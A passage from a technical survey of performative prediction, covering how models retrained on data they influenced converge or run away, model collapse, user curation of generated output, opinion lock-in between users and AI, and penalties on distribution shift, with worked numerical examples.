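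Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge, and that a steady supply of real text has a similar effect when language models train on their own output.

### Where the principle stops

These results assume that the response is linear in the prediction and that the model can't alter the signal. The tanh example breaks the first assumption. Its response is S-shaped, but Hardt shows that some S-shaped responses still lead to a linear recursion, for instance when the log-odds of a yes (the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no) depend linearly on the log-odds that the model predicts and the developer uses the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes. The tanh response is not linear on the log-odds scale either. It allows two opposite consensuses because it amplifies small leans and flattens large ones.

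Normalization wouldn't help there, because the model estimates only one number. Rescaling a single number to size 1 leaves only its sign, so a model with the wrong sign is the starting point that Hardt excludes. Even with a linear response, if the signal is 0.1 in favour and β is 0.9, a model that starts at −1 produces an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Normalization turns this back into −1. The theorem is about ranking many items, and provides little reassurance about opinion on a single question.

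Retraining can also settle on the wrong ranking when the model influences some items more than others, even if β is below 1 for every item. Without normalization, Hardt finds that each item's stable prediction is its signal divided by one minus its β. Suppose a good video has a signal of 0.3 and a β of 0.25, while a worse one has a signal of 0.2 but a β of 0.75, perhaps because its audience watches whatever the platform puts first. The stable predictions are 0.4 and 0.8, so the worse video ranks higher.

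With normalization, Hardt allows feedback strength to differ between patterns in the predictions, but his guarantee fails if the strength for some pattern unrelated to quality exceeds α + β. Suppose α is 0.1, β, the feedback strength for quality, is 0.9, and the strength for how outrageous a video is is 1.2. The recursion then settles about 70° away from quality, unless the first model gave no weight to outrageousness.

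Finally, the platform must keep collecting data on every item. It may show some videos much less than others, but if it stops showing a video altogether, retraining can't correct the prediction for that video.

### When part of the data changes for other reasons

*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) splits the data into a share that responds to the model and a share w that doesn't. The unresponsive share may still change from round to round for reasons outside the developer's control, such as the seasons or a new policy. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − w)εL/γ, so the limit on ε rises from γ/L to γ/((1 − w)L).

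In the tanh example, ε is 2 and γ/L is 1, so retraining has a single stable model once more than half of the data come from people the model doesn't influence. If those people are evenly divided, opinion returns to an even split from any starting point. If they make up only 30% of the data, the two consensuses remain but are weaker, at about −0.57 and 0.57.

The drawback is that the stable model moves whenever the outside share changes, and a developer who retrains is always one round behind. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss, compared with deploying each round's stable model, is at most a constant times the starting distance plus the whole distance the stable model travels.

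A simulation of loan applicants, based on a credit data set of 30,000 people, illustrated this. When the outside group changed at random each round, the extra loss was greater the longer the group's share of the data stayed large. When the group never changed, the extra loss was smaller the longer its share stayed large, and the loss was smallest when all of the data came from that group. A group that does not respond to the model therefore helps most if it also does not change over time.

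Outside change also makes feedback harder to measure. In Hardt's linear recursion, a developer can calculate β from any three successive models, even if retraining diverges, because each change in θ is β times the one before. But if a news event raises s from 0.2 to 0.25 between the first two rounds of the two-group example, θ goes from 0 to 0.2 to 0.3, and the developer calculates β as 0.5, twice its real value.

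### Populations with memory

The distribution map treats the population as depending only on the deployed model, but real populations often depend on their past state too. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who may need months to build up the credit history that a new model rewards. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) replaced the map with a rule in which the next population depends on both the deployed model and the current population. They found necessary and sufficient conditions for retraining to converge, and showed that when it does, it ends near an optimal model. Their framework also covers groups that respond at different speeds because they differ in information and resources.

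If opinion responds slowly to forecasts, the swings can die out. Take the oscillating two-group example, with β at −1.25, but let opinion move only halfway to its new level in each round. Starting from 50%, retraining now gives 60%, 58.8% and then 58.9%, which is the stable forecast. The developer can get a similar effect by mixing old data with new. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that using past data can improve convergence without further assumptions. In this example, training on equal parts of the last two rounds makes the swings shrink by about a fifth per round. With β at 1.25, a slower response or older data only slows the runaway growth and does not stop it.

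Lasting memory can turn weak feedback into runaway growth. With β at 0.25, retraining would normally stop at a forecast of 76.7% for group A. But if people also adopt a tenth of each shift as their own view, and nothing pulls them back, the signal s rises a little every round. The forecast rises with it and reaches 100% at the 23rd retraining, although the feedback strength in each round is still only 0.25. This example breaks Hardt's other assumption, that the model can't alter the signal. It also differs from the geometric decay that, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Brown and colleagues assumed. For opinions, the important question may be how much of a shift people keep after they stop hearing from the model.

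Memory also complicates the definition of a good outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest long-term loss when the developer deploys it forever. This definition leaves out developers who use one model to shape the population and then switch to another to benefit from the result.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* considers sequences of models instead of a single one, and allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far. A sequence is stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. The 1, 0, 1, 0 sequence is not stable, since a fixed forecast of one half would have had a much lower loss on the same data. A sequence that alternates between 0.499 and 0.501 is nearly stable, because its loss is 0.251 and the fixed forecast's would have been 0.25. A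 sequence can therefore be nearly stable even where no stable model exists.

### Several developers

People often receive predictions from more than one model. Hardt lists games between learners among the existing extensions of the convergence theory, and the two-group example shows why these games matter.

Suppose two developers each publish forecasts for the same groups, each with a feedback strength β of 0.6, and both retrain on the resulting opinions. After one round their forecasts are identical, because they fit the same data. They then act like a single model with a β of 1.2, and the forecasts climb to 100%. A developer that varied only its own forecast would measure a β of 0.6 and wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

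Competition can also weaken the incentive to steer. With a β of 0.25, a single developer who minimizes performative risk forecasts 90% for group A. If two developers share that influence equally and each minimizes its own risk given what the other publishes, both forecast 82%. Each still bears the full loss from its own error but has only half as much influence over the groups. As the number of developers grows, their forecasts approach the accurate 76.7%. Competition reduces deliberate exaggeration in this example, but it does not reduce the drift from 70% to 76.7% that retraining causes.

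### Learning from people who have already reacted

These calculations all assume that the developer sees the whole population, but developers often test a model on some users before releasing it to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a model trained on such a sample will work for the whole population, which also reacts to the model. They assume a limit on how strongly people can react, but they don't assume a particular form of reaction.

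Rodemann and colleagues' main result is an upper limit on how much worse the model can be than the best available one. Part of this limit comes from sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of sampled people whose data change after they receive predictions, and a larger sample reduces it only if that share falls. Repeated retraining on the same people increases that part, and if those people react strongly enough, it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

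In the worst case, people in the sample act as the model predicts, while people in the wider population act against its predictions. For example, a navigation company might test its app in San Francisco, where drivers trust the forecasts and make them come true, and then release it to the whole Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. The test data would look excellent but be badly misleading.

To see how large the limit is in practice, they used German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded characteristic that had changed two weeks later. Treating these changes as reactions to a model's predictions, they calculated with 95% confidence that the model's loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this limit, and the 3% of people whose characteristics changed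 account for the rest. For comparison, forecasting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69.

The figure is a worst-case bound, so the real gap may be much smaller. The records don't include past predictions, so nobody can tell which changes were reactions to a prediction. Rodemann and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration.

They then simulated a job centre that gives training to the people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and assumed that the training always works. The more people the centre trained, the weaker the guarantee became for its next model's predictions about new clients.

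Rodemann and colleagues advise using the first model, which learned from people before they reacted, and using the later data to estimate how many people will react. Hardt's result that repeated retraining finds the signal rests on different assumptions. Hardt assumes a developer with unlimited data and a population that responds linearly, so the model's influence follows a known pattern and the signal can build up over many rounds. Rodemann and colleagues allow any reaction up to a certain size, including reactions that differ between the sample and the population. In that case, more rounds of retraining can add more distortion.

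## Theory: language models retrained on text and opinions they have shaped

A language model can affect later training data directly, through the text it adds to the web, and indirectly, by influencing the people who read its answers. Much of the theory covers only the direct route and assumes that people's writing stays the same. The results change if people have come to write more like the model or to prefer answers like its own.

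### Training on generated text

According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues introduced the concept of *model collapse*, the gradual degradation of generative models trained repeatedly on their own output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to the models losing more information about the real data with every round of training.

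Suppose that 1% of people's posts contain a certain phrase and a developer trains a model on 100 posts. The chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase is 37%. If none does, the model never produces it, and later models trained only on generated posts can't recover it. The shares of more common phrases also rise and fall by chance, and any phrase that reaches 0% stays there. The chance that two random posts use different phrases halves on average every 69 rounds of retraining. Training on a larger sample slows this loss of variety but doesn't stop it.

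New human text can bring lost phrases back. If people write ten of the 100 posts in each round, the phrase has about a 10% chance per round of returning. Keeping the old data also helps. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. In the example, the posts that contained the phrase would stay in the training set.

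Researchers disagree about whether mixing real and generated data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists despite mixing. The disagreement may be partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings in the literature: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and flaws of earlier models that later ones amplify. Their own result is about the first, and a model whose error stays limited may still be worse than one trained on human text alone.

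### How long a flawed first model lasts

Hardt calculates how quickly human text corrects a model's initial errors when the model trains on a mixture of human text and its own output. He again assumes unlimited data, which removes the sampling error that made the phrase disappear. With unlimited data, a model trained only on its own output stays exactly as it was, including any errors it started with.

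Under the standard loss for language models, the best fit gives each next word the same probability as its frequency in the training text after the same preceding words. Retraining on a mixture of texts therefore gives a model that matches the mixture. Let P* be the word probabilities in human text, P₀ those of the first model and Pₜ those of the model after t rounds. If a share q of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is new human text, then

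- Pₜ − P* = qᵗ(P₀ − P*)

With 10% human text, q is 0.9, and the initial error halves in about seven rounds.

The human share can even shrink over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1/(t + 1) of the error is left after t rounds. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size. Hardt's general condition is that the human shares of all rounds must add up to infinity.

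Correction is much slower if the developer keeps all old data. Suppose each round adds an amount r of new human text and an amount g of text from the latest model. Generated text doesn't change the mixture, because the latest model already matches it, but it makes the pool larger. The new human text is therefore a smaller and smaller part of the whole, and the error shrinks only in proportion to

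- t^(−r/(r + g))

If 10% of each addition is human text, the exponent is −0.1, so the error halves only when t grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Halving the initial error therefore takes on the order of 1,000 rounds, depending on the size of the first data set. It takes about 1,500 if that data set was as large as one round's additions. If half of each addition is human text, the initial error halves in four rounds, compared with one round for a developer who discards old data.

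This is consistent with the finding that old data protect against collapse. P₀ is the model that fits the first data set. If that data set was a fair sample of human text, there is no initial error, and keeping it protects later models from losing rare phrases. But keeping a skewed data set, perhaps one drawn from early web users who were unlike everyone else, preserves the skew.

### When people's own writing has moved

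People who read a model's answers may start to write more like the model. Hardt's analysis leaves this effect out. It assumes that P*, the distribution of human text, never changes, so every new batch of human text is as good as the first. The calculation below includes the effect.

Let H be the share of people's posts that favour the city's charge for drivers, and P the share of the model's answers that favour it. In each round, people's posts move a fraction c of the way towards the model and stay moved, and the developer trains the next model on a mixture:

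- next H = (1 − c)H + cP
- next P = (1 − q)H + qP

Suppose half of all posts favour the charge at first, but 80% of the first model's output does. Half of each training set is model-generated (q = 0.5), and people move a tenth of the way towards the model's view each round (c = 0.1). The last column of the table shows a different population. Their posts also lean a tenth of the way from their original views towards the current model's, but they return to their original views whenever the model does.

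| Round | Posts in favour, if people stay moved | Answers in favour, if people stay moved | Answers in favour, if people return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 59% | 59.1% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 56.6% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 54.9% | 55.6% | 52.7% |
| Limit | 55% | 55% | 50% |

If people stay moved, the sum (1 − q)H + cP is the same in every round. It starts at 0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 33. In the end H and P are equal, so 0.6 times their common value must also be 33, which makes that value 55%. In general, both converge to a mixture of people's original posts and the first model, in which the first model has the weight

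- c/(c + 1 − q)

Here that weight is one sixth, and it is permanent. New human text can't remove the first model's slant because people now write with that slant. If 90% of each training set is model-generated, the weight rises to one half, and posts and answers both end at 65%.

If people return to their original views, the slant fades. It follows Hardt's first formula, with q + c(1 − q) in place of q. Here that expression equals 0.55, so 45% of the remaining slant disappears in each round.

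Real people probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they keep their changed views but drift 1% of the way back to their original ones each round. The first model's weight then falls quickly to about one sixth, as before, and afterwards halves about every 83 rounds. The slant eventually disappears, but if developers retrain once or twice a year, each halving takes decades.

A developer could also remove the slant with old text. If posts from before the first model make up a tenth of each training set, in place of some of the current posts, the remaining slant halves about every 40 rounds, both in the answers and in what people write. But the old posts would also pull people back from changes of mind that had nothing to do with the model. If the city tried the charge and most residents came to like it, this developer's models would slowly move their opinions back toward those in the old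 posts.

### Users who choose what the next model learns from

People also influence the next model by choosing among the current model's outputs, which researchers call *curation*. For example, they post the image they like best out of four, or rate one answer above another. Suppose an assistant answers the question about the charge either favourably or unfavourably, and each user sees two random answers and posts the one they prefer. When the two differ, 60% of users choose the favourable answer. If half of the assistant's answers are favourable, 55% of the posted ones will be. If the developer trains the next model only on posted answers, 55% of its answers will be favourable, and a second round of selection and training raises this to 60%. After ten rounds, 89% of the answers are favourable, and the share continues towards 100%.

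The users in this example were split 60 to 40 throughout and none of them changed their mind, but the answers that 40% of them preferred have almost disappeared.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) studies this process for a single model and users with fixed preferences. Each output has a *reward*, a number for how much users like it, and users are more likely to pick outputs with higher rewards. In each round, curation multiplies an output's probability by a factor that rises with its reward, so small differences compound. The model converges to producing only the outputs with the highest reward, so several can survive only if their rewards are exactly equal. Curation can't add new outputs, because an output with zero probability stays at zero.

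Human data limit this effect. If half of each training set in the example consists of human answers that are evenly split, the model settles at 55% favourable instead of 100%.

Wei and Zhang, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), simulated curation with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. Airplanes had the highest reward, and the model produced more and more of them over successive rounds. They also simulated malicious users who picked images to mislead the developer. Adding real images brought the output closer to the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to protect the model from these users.

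### Curation with more than one model

Ferbach's result assumes that a model learns only from its own curated output and perhaps some real data. On the web, developers also collect output from other companies' models that other users have curated. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each learn from a mixture of real data, generated data and curated data, some of it from the other model.

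Their convergence theorem uses Perdomo and colleagues' conditions on the loss and limits how sensitive each model's data can be to both models. One limit is that the two models' factors εL/γ must add up to less than one, much as the two developers' feedback strengths added up in the two-group example. If each training set contains enough real data, these limits hold and retraining converges to a single stable pair of models from any starting point. Training on generated data changes how well each model in the stable pair matches its users' preferences, but at most in proportion to the share of generated data.

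More curation doesn't always bring a model closer to what its users want. Suppose users of a caption-writing model want accurate captions, and their choices push the captions half a unit towards accuracy but also one unit towards vividness. An image model learns from the captions, and the caption model learns from the image model's output in turn. Suppose that this detour costs 0.9 units of accuracy for every unit of vividness, and adds 0.9 units of vividness for every unit of accuracy. The captions then settle where

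- accuracy = 0.5 − 0.9 × vividness
- vividness = 1 + 0.9 × accuracy

The solution is an accuracy of −0.22 and a vividness of 0.80. The users' choices favoured accuracy, but the captions end up less accurate than they would have been without curation.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a text model and an image model, in which each unit of curation directly improves the text model by one unit but lowers its final score by half a unit. However, the link between the models is so strong that retraining moves away from the stable point, so the developers would never observe that result. Their simulations, which used two simple models with 24 parameters each and curated only one, are better evidence. When the link was strong, more curation improved the curated model but made the other one worse. They report that the benefit of curation also varied in experiments with small language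 models and with image generators, where one group of users preferred warm colours and the other cool ones.

They also prove that curation does improve a model if users' choices push it almost directly towards a higher reward and the link to the other model doesn't distort that push too much. To check whether these conditions hold, a developer would need to know how the other company's model responds.

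### Preferences that change along with the model

Users' tastes may also depend on what they have seen. In the example of the two kinds of answers, suppose users have no fixed preference. When they see one answer of each kind, the chance that they choose the favourable one equals the share of favourable answers the assistant has been giving. If that share starts at 55%, it rises to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83%, 92% and 98%. If it starts at 45%, it falls towards zero just as quickly. Users end up actually preferring the kind of answer that becomes dominant, but a small initial lead determines which kind that is, as in the tanh example, rather than users' existing taste, as it does when preferences are fixed.

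Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a more general version. They describe each output with a list of features, such as a text's topic and tone, and users' current preferences with a similar list. The closer the two lists match, the higher the reward. After each round, users' preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

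If the developer trains only on curated output, any one output can be an end state, where the model produces only that output and users like exactly that output's features. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in" and prove that the system converges to such a state if it starts close enough and no other output has the same features.

"Close enough" is a strict condition. If the outputs have no features in common and users choose from a very large number of candidates, the eventual winner must already make up more than 87.5% of the first model's output, and users' preferences must already be close to it. If users choose between only two candidates, as sharply as in the experiments below, the winner must start above 99.99%. The theorem shows that a near-monopoly sustains itself, but not that a small lead grows into one. The two-answer example suggests that a small lead can grow this way,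 but only under the simple rule assumed there.

Real data can prevent lock-in here too. Wei and colleagues prove that if generated data make up a small enough share of each training set, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. Their proof requires that share to be below one sixth even if users choose almost at random, and below about one part in ten billion with the sharpness of choice in their experiments. In the two-answer example, by contrast, evenly split human answers are enough to prevent lock-in if they make up a third of each training set. If they make up only a fifth, the assistant settles at 85% or 15%, depending on which kind of answer had the early lead.

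Because the proof is conservative, the experiments are more informative about how much real data a developer might need. Wei and colleagues ran 20 rounds with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images, and a formula that stood in for users chose 5,000 of them. When the developer used only generated images and the formula initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When the formula initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% real images, all classes stayed close to 10% in both cases.

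These runs provide little evidence about changing preferences. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, and they hardly had to change because they entirely favoured the eventual winning class from the start. Fixed preferences would have led to almost the same result. Wei and colleagues report that lock-in remained when they varied the speed of adaptation, but a better test would start with users who have no strong preference and measure whether a small lead grows.

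They also looked for the cheapest real data that would keep certain kinds of output from disappearing. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8% of the output images, and assumed that real images of these four classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as images of airplanes or cars. When half of the data was generated and the real images were split equally among all classes, each of the four made up only 5.9% to 7.7%. When the researchers instead chose how many real images to use from each class, all four stayed above 8% even with 67% generated data. This cost about 7% more than the equal split that fell short, and a third less than an equal split with only 20% generated data.

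### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of model, in which people try to learn a fact and keep receiving new evidence about it. The paper defines *lock-in* as a state in which a set of beliefs is dominant and persistent. In the model, lock-in can happen even though everyone combines evidence by Bayes' theorem, because people misjudge where some of the evidence came from.

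N − 1 users and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, each of them takes a new measurement with an independent random error. A user's *private belief* is the average of that user's own measurements. Their *aggregate belief* also includes what the AI has told them, and the AI forms its own aggregate belief from those of all users. Everyone weights each belief by its confidence, which is the reciprocal of its variance. The AI multiplies each user's confidence by a trust weight λ₁, and users multiply the AI's confidence by a trust weight λ₂:

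- AI's confidence = its own evidence + λ₁ × the sum of all users' confidence
- a user's confidence = that user's own evidence + λ₂ × the AI's confidence

Each side mistakenly treats the other's belief as independent evidence. A user who hears the AI's estimate doesn't realize that it already contains the user's own estimate from the previous round. When evidence has gone from the AI to all the users and back, it counts again with a weight of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

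If this product is 0.9, each piece of evidence counts once, then another 0.9 times, then 0.81 times and so on, for a total of ten times. People are then far too confident, but their estimates still approach the truth. If the product is above 1, the sum has no limit. Confidence grows exponentially while the real evidence grows only by a constant amount per round, so new measurements soon have almost no influence. Qiu and colleagues prove that aggregate beliefs converge to the true value with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is above 1. A more general version of the theorem covers any network of people and AIs, where convergence again fails if confidence grows as it circulates.

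The paper's theorem uses the symbol for private beliefs, but its proof is about aggregate beliefs. Private beliefs approach the truth anyway, because they average more and more independent measurements.

"False" in this theorem only means "not exactly right". Suppose there are 100 users and both trust weights are about 0.105, so the product is 1.1. The final consensus then depends mostly on the first few dozen rounds of measurements by all the users, and its error is typically about 2% of the error of a single measurement. A user working alone would need thousands of measurements to do as well. With both trust weights at 0.5, the consensus depends almost entirely on the first one or two rounds, but it still averages the measurements of 100 people.

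The consensus is more dangerous if people's early errors are not independent, a case the model excludes. If a misleading news story affects everyone's first measurements in the same way, averaging doesn't remove the error, and later evidence comes too late to correct it. The same is true if the facts change after the consensus has formed.

With many users, the condition for lock-in would be easy to meet if the AI adds up their confidence. With a million users, trust weights just above 0.001 would be enough. If the AI instead counted all of them as one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many users there were. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each person less in a larger group, and give the example that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less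 than a talk with five friends. Whether a chat assistant's confidence grows in proportion to the number of people it learns from is an empirical question, and it matters more here than the exact level of trust.

The main theorem also assumes that trust never changes. Qiu and colleagues extend it to trust that varies slowly, provided the product always stays above 1 by some margin. Their proof has a gap, because it requires a network in which everyone can influence everyone else in the same number of steps, which is impossible when users talk only to the AI. The conclusion still holds, because each round trip between the users and the AI multiplies confidence by more than 1.

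Lock-in is reversible, however, if trust falls far enough. Suppose the product is 1.1 for 100 rounds. A return trip takes two rounds, so repeated counting multiplies confidence by about 117. If users then become more sceptical and the product falls to 0.9, this excess disappears after about 90 more rounds, and new evidence counts again. A permanent false consensus therefore requires people to keep trusting the AI even as their own evidence increasingly contradicts it. Some people might well do so, particularly if they rarely check anything for themselves. Qiu and colleagues also mention human fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data as forces against lock-in, but their model includes neither. They also searched simulated agents and chat logs for signs of lock-in.

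*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) replaces Bayesian users with people who, in each round, adopt a weighted average of the beliefs they see, including the output of an AI trained on the population's beliefs. Another weight determines how much the AI relies on its own past output instead of people's current beliefs. The paper compares how far people end up from the truth with and without the AI.

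This kind of averaging doesn't track how confident people are in their beliefs, so confidence can't grow out of control and no level of trust triggers lock-in. The calculation with H and P is a simple example. A consensus formed by averaging always lies between the lowest and highest initial beliefs, and its accuracy depends on whose beliefs get the most weight. An AI trained mainly on one group's posts would give that group's initial errors more weight in what everyone comes to believe.

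## Theory: how penalties on distribution shift move the fixed points

A developer who doesn't want a model to change people's opinions might add a cost for such changes to the training objective. A *distribution-shift penalty* charges for moving the population's data away from a chosen baseline, such as the opinions people held before the first model. Under ordinary retraining, this penalty does nothing. If φ is the model now in use and D₀ is the baseline, retraining with the penalty looks for the θ that minimizes

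- Risk(θ, D(φ)) + λ × (distance between D(φ) and D₀)²

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The second term depends on φ but not on θ, so it is the same for every candidate model. In the two-group example, a forecast of 70% moves group A from 70% to 75%. With λ = 4, the penalty is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, and the developer pays that 0.01 whichever forecast comes next. The best forecast is still 75%, and every fixed point stays where it was.

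The penalty affects the choice of model only if the developer replaces D(φ) with D(θ), the population that the candidate would produce. The developer then has to predict how people would respond to a model that nobody has deployed. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, ordinary retraining accounts only for learning, while a shift penalty falls under steering. A developer who can calculate the penalty can therefore also calculate how to steer the population.

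### Penalizing the population's movement

The figures for the two groups below are worked calculations rather than published results. As before, the stable signal s is 0.2 and the feedback strength β is 0.25. If the baseline is the population without a model, a forecast θ shifts each group by βθ, so the developer minimizes

- PR(θ) + λβ²θ² = 1/4 − 2sθ + (1 − 2β + λβ²)θ²

The lowest point is at θ = s/(1 − 2β + λβ²).

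| Weight λ | Forecast for A | Share of A saying yes | Shift from 70% | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.170 |
| 4 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 6.7 points | 0.179 |
| 8 | 70% | 75% | 5 points | 0.190 |
| 20 | 61.4% | 72.9% | 2.9 points | 0.211 |
| 100 | 53.0% | 70.7% | 0.7 points | 0.239 |

With λ = 4 (in general, λ = 1/β), the developer publishes the stable forecast of 76.7%. The penalty then exactly cancels the gain from exaggerating, but opinion still drifts as far as it does under ordinary retraining. A heavier penalty reduces the drift only by making the forecast too low. With λ = 100, opinion hardly moves, but the forecast is close to 50% for both groups and is almost uninformative.

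This happens because even an accurate forecast moves people in this example. In the population that Tsoy and colleagues studied, a correct forecast doesn't move people. In the earlier example, where 76.7% of such a population would say yes anyway, a shift penalty with λ = 4 lowers the developer's forecast from 90% to 85.6%, and λ = 20 lowers it to 80.5%. As λ grows, the forecast approaches the true share of 76.7%. So a strong shift penalty brings a model's forecast close to the truth if people respond only to errors, but makes it uninformative if they respond to any forecast that favors one answer.

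If the developer measures the shift each round from the latest population instead of the original one, the penalty only delays the steering. With λ = 4, the first forecast for group A is again 76.7%. But the resulting population becomes the new baseline, so the next forecasts are 85.6% and 88.5%, and they eventually reach 90%.

An old baseline has the opposite problem, because opinion can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the city tries the charge, group A likes it and group B doesn't, so that without a model 80% of A and 20% of B would now say yes. If the baseline still has A at 70% and λ is 20, the developer's best forecast for A is 38.6%, which holds A at 77.1% instead of 80%. The penalty, though intended to prevent steering, would then reward the developer for telling group A that most of its members oppose a charge that most of them favour, to undo a change of mind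 that came from experience.

### Penalizing large predictions

A ridge penalty is simpler. It adds δθ² to the loss, which makes large values of θ costly. It does affect ordinary retraining, because it depends on the candidate model. In the two-group example, retraining now replaces θ with (s + βθ)/(1 + δ), and the fixed point is

- θ = s/(1 + δ − β)

With δ = 0.25, this is 0.2, so the forecast for group A is 70%.

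Statisticians normally use ridge penalties to keep a model from fitting noise in a small sample. Hardt uses one to control the model's influence, even when the developer has unlimited data. He proved that in his linear recursion, retraining with the penalty converges from every starting point if and only if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. This agrees with the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, because the penalty increases the loss's curvature, which allows retraining to converge for more sensitive populations.

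Hardt suggests δ = 2β as a choice that always works for positive feedback. If β is 1.25, retraining without a penalty drives the forecast for group A to 100%. With δ = 2.5, the forecast settles at 58.9%, while 81.1% of the group say yes. The penalty stops the runaway growth, but the model still settles on a forecast that is 22 points too low, and opinion still moves 11 points.

Hardt's answer to the inaccuracy is that the penalized model still contains the signal s, on a smaller scale. A developer who knows β can recover s by multiplying the penalized θ by 1 + δ − β. Here, 0.0889 × 2.25 is 0.2, which means that 70% of group A would have said yes without a model. The developer can find β from successive models as before, except that each change in θ is now β/(1 + δ) times the previous one.

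A single scale factor is not enough when feedback differs between items, because each item's fixed point is its signal divided by (1 + δ − its feedback strength). In the earlier example, the worse of the two videos ranked first because its feedback was stronger. With δ = 0.75, both predictions are 0.2, and with any larger δ the better video ranks first.

So a heavy enough penalty corrects the order here, because it makes the model's influence small compared with the signal. But this works only if people respond to the size of the prediction. A platform that ranks videos by their predictions would show the same page if the penalty halved every prediction. Hardt's formulas don't describe such a platform unless the developer models how ranking affects exposure.

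### How strong a ridge penalty should be

The right penalty strength depends on which population the developer wants to predict. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2026), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, test models on the population as it would be without any model's influence. They chose this test partly so that a developer can't score well by making people easier to predict. They find that when data are plentiful, the best penalty is proportional to the average feedback strength, and equal to it if the model's input features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

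In the two-group example, their rule gives δ = 0.25 and a forecast of 70% for group A, the share that would say yes without a model. By this standard the forecast is perfect, even though it is five points below the actual share of 75%. The standard suits a developer who wants to know what people would think without a model's influence, but not one who wants to predict how they will vote.

When feedback is self-negating, the best penalty is negative, meaning the developer rewards large predictions. With β at −0.25, retraining without a penalty settles at a forecast of 66% for group A, because people move against the forecast, which hides part of the signal. A penalty of −0.25 brings the forecast back to 70%.

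Cyffers and colleagues also find that the penalty can fully undo the model's influence only if feedback is equally strong for every feature and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance. Suppose β is 0.25 for group A and 0.75 for group B. Group A would need a penalty of 0.25 and group B one of 0.75. The paper's formula, an approximation for weak feedback, sets the penalty to the average, 0.5. The forecasts are then 66% for A and 23.3% for B, instead of the correct 70% and 30%. A somewhat heavier penalty comes closer, but no single penalty gets both groups right. The penalty still helps a lot, because without it the forecast for group B would fall to 0%.

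These results change when the model has more features than the developer has examples. The ridge penalty then also has to control noise, and it shrinks real effects along with the false ones. Cyffers and colleagues show that self-reinforcing feedback improves the best achievable accuracy here, probably because it amplifies real effects that the penalty would otherwise shrink too much. The best penalty rises with feedback strength if the outcomes contain little noise and falls if they contain a lot, so a developer with few examples can't assume that stronger feedback calls for a larger penalty.

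### Using a penalty to reach the optimal model

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, instead wanted retraining to end at the performatively optimal model. In their example, the model predicts a number, and both the average and the spread of people's answers depend on the prediction.

Suppose people name the charge they would accept. When the forecast is €0, they name €2 on average, with a standard deviation of €1. Each euro added to the forecast raises both the average and the standard deviation by €0.50. Retraining settles at €4, where the forecast matches the average but the standard deviation is €3. The optimal forecast is €1. People then name €2.50 on average, with a standard deviation of €1.50, so the forecast is €1.50 too low, but the expected squared error is half what it is at €4. A ridge penalty with δ = 1.5 makes retraining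 settle at €1.

Kabra and Patel derived a formula for this penalty, but they acknowledge that a developer would need a good estimate of all the quantities that describe the public's response to use it. A developer who had such an estimate could calculate the optimal forecast directly. The formula also works only if the stable and optimal forecasts have the same sign, a condition missing from their theorem, because a ridge penalty can shrink a forecast towards zero but not past it.

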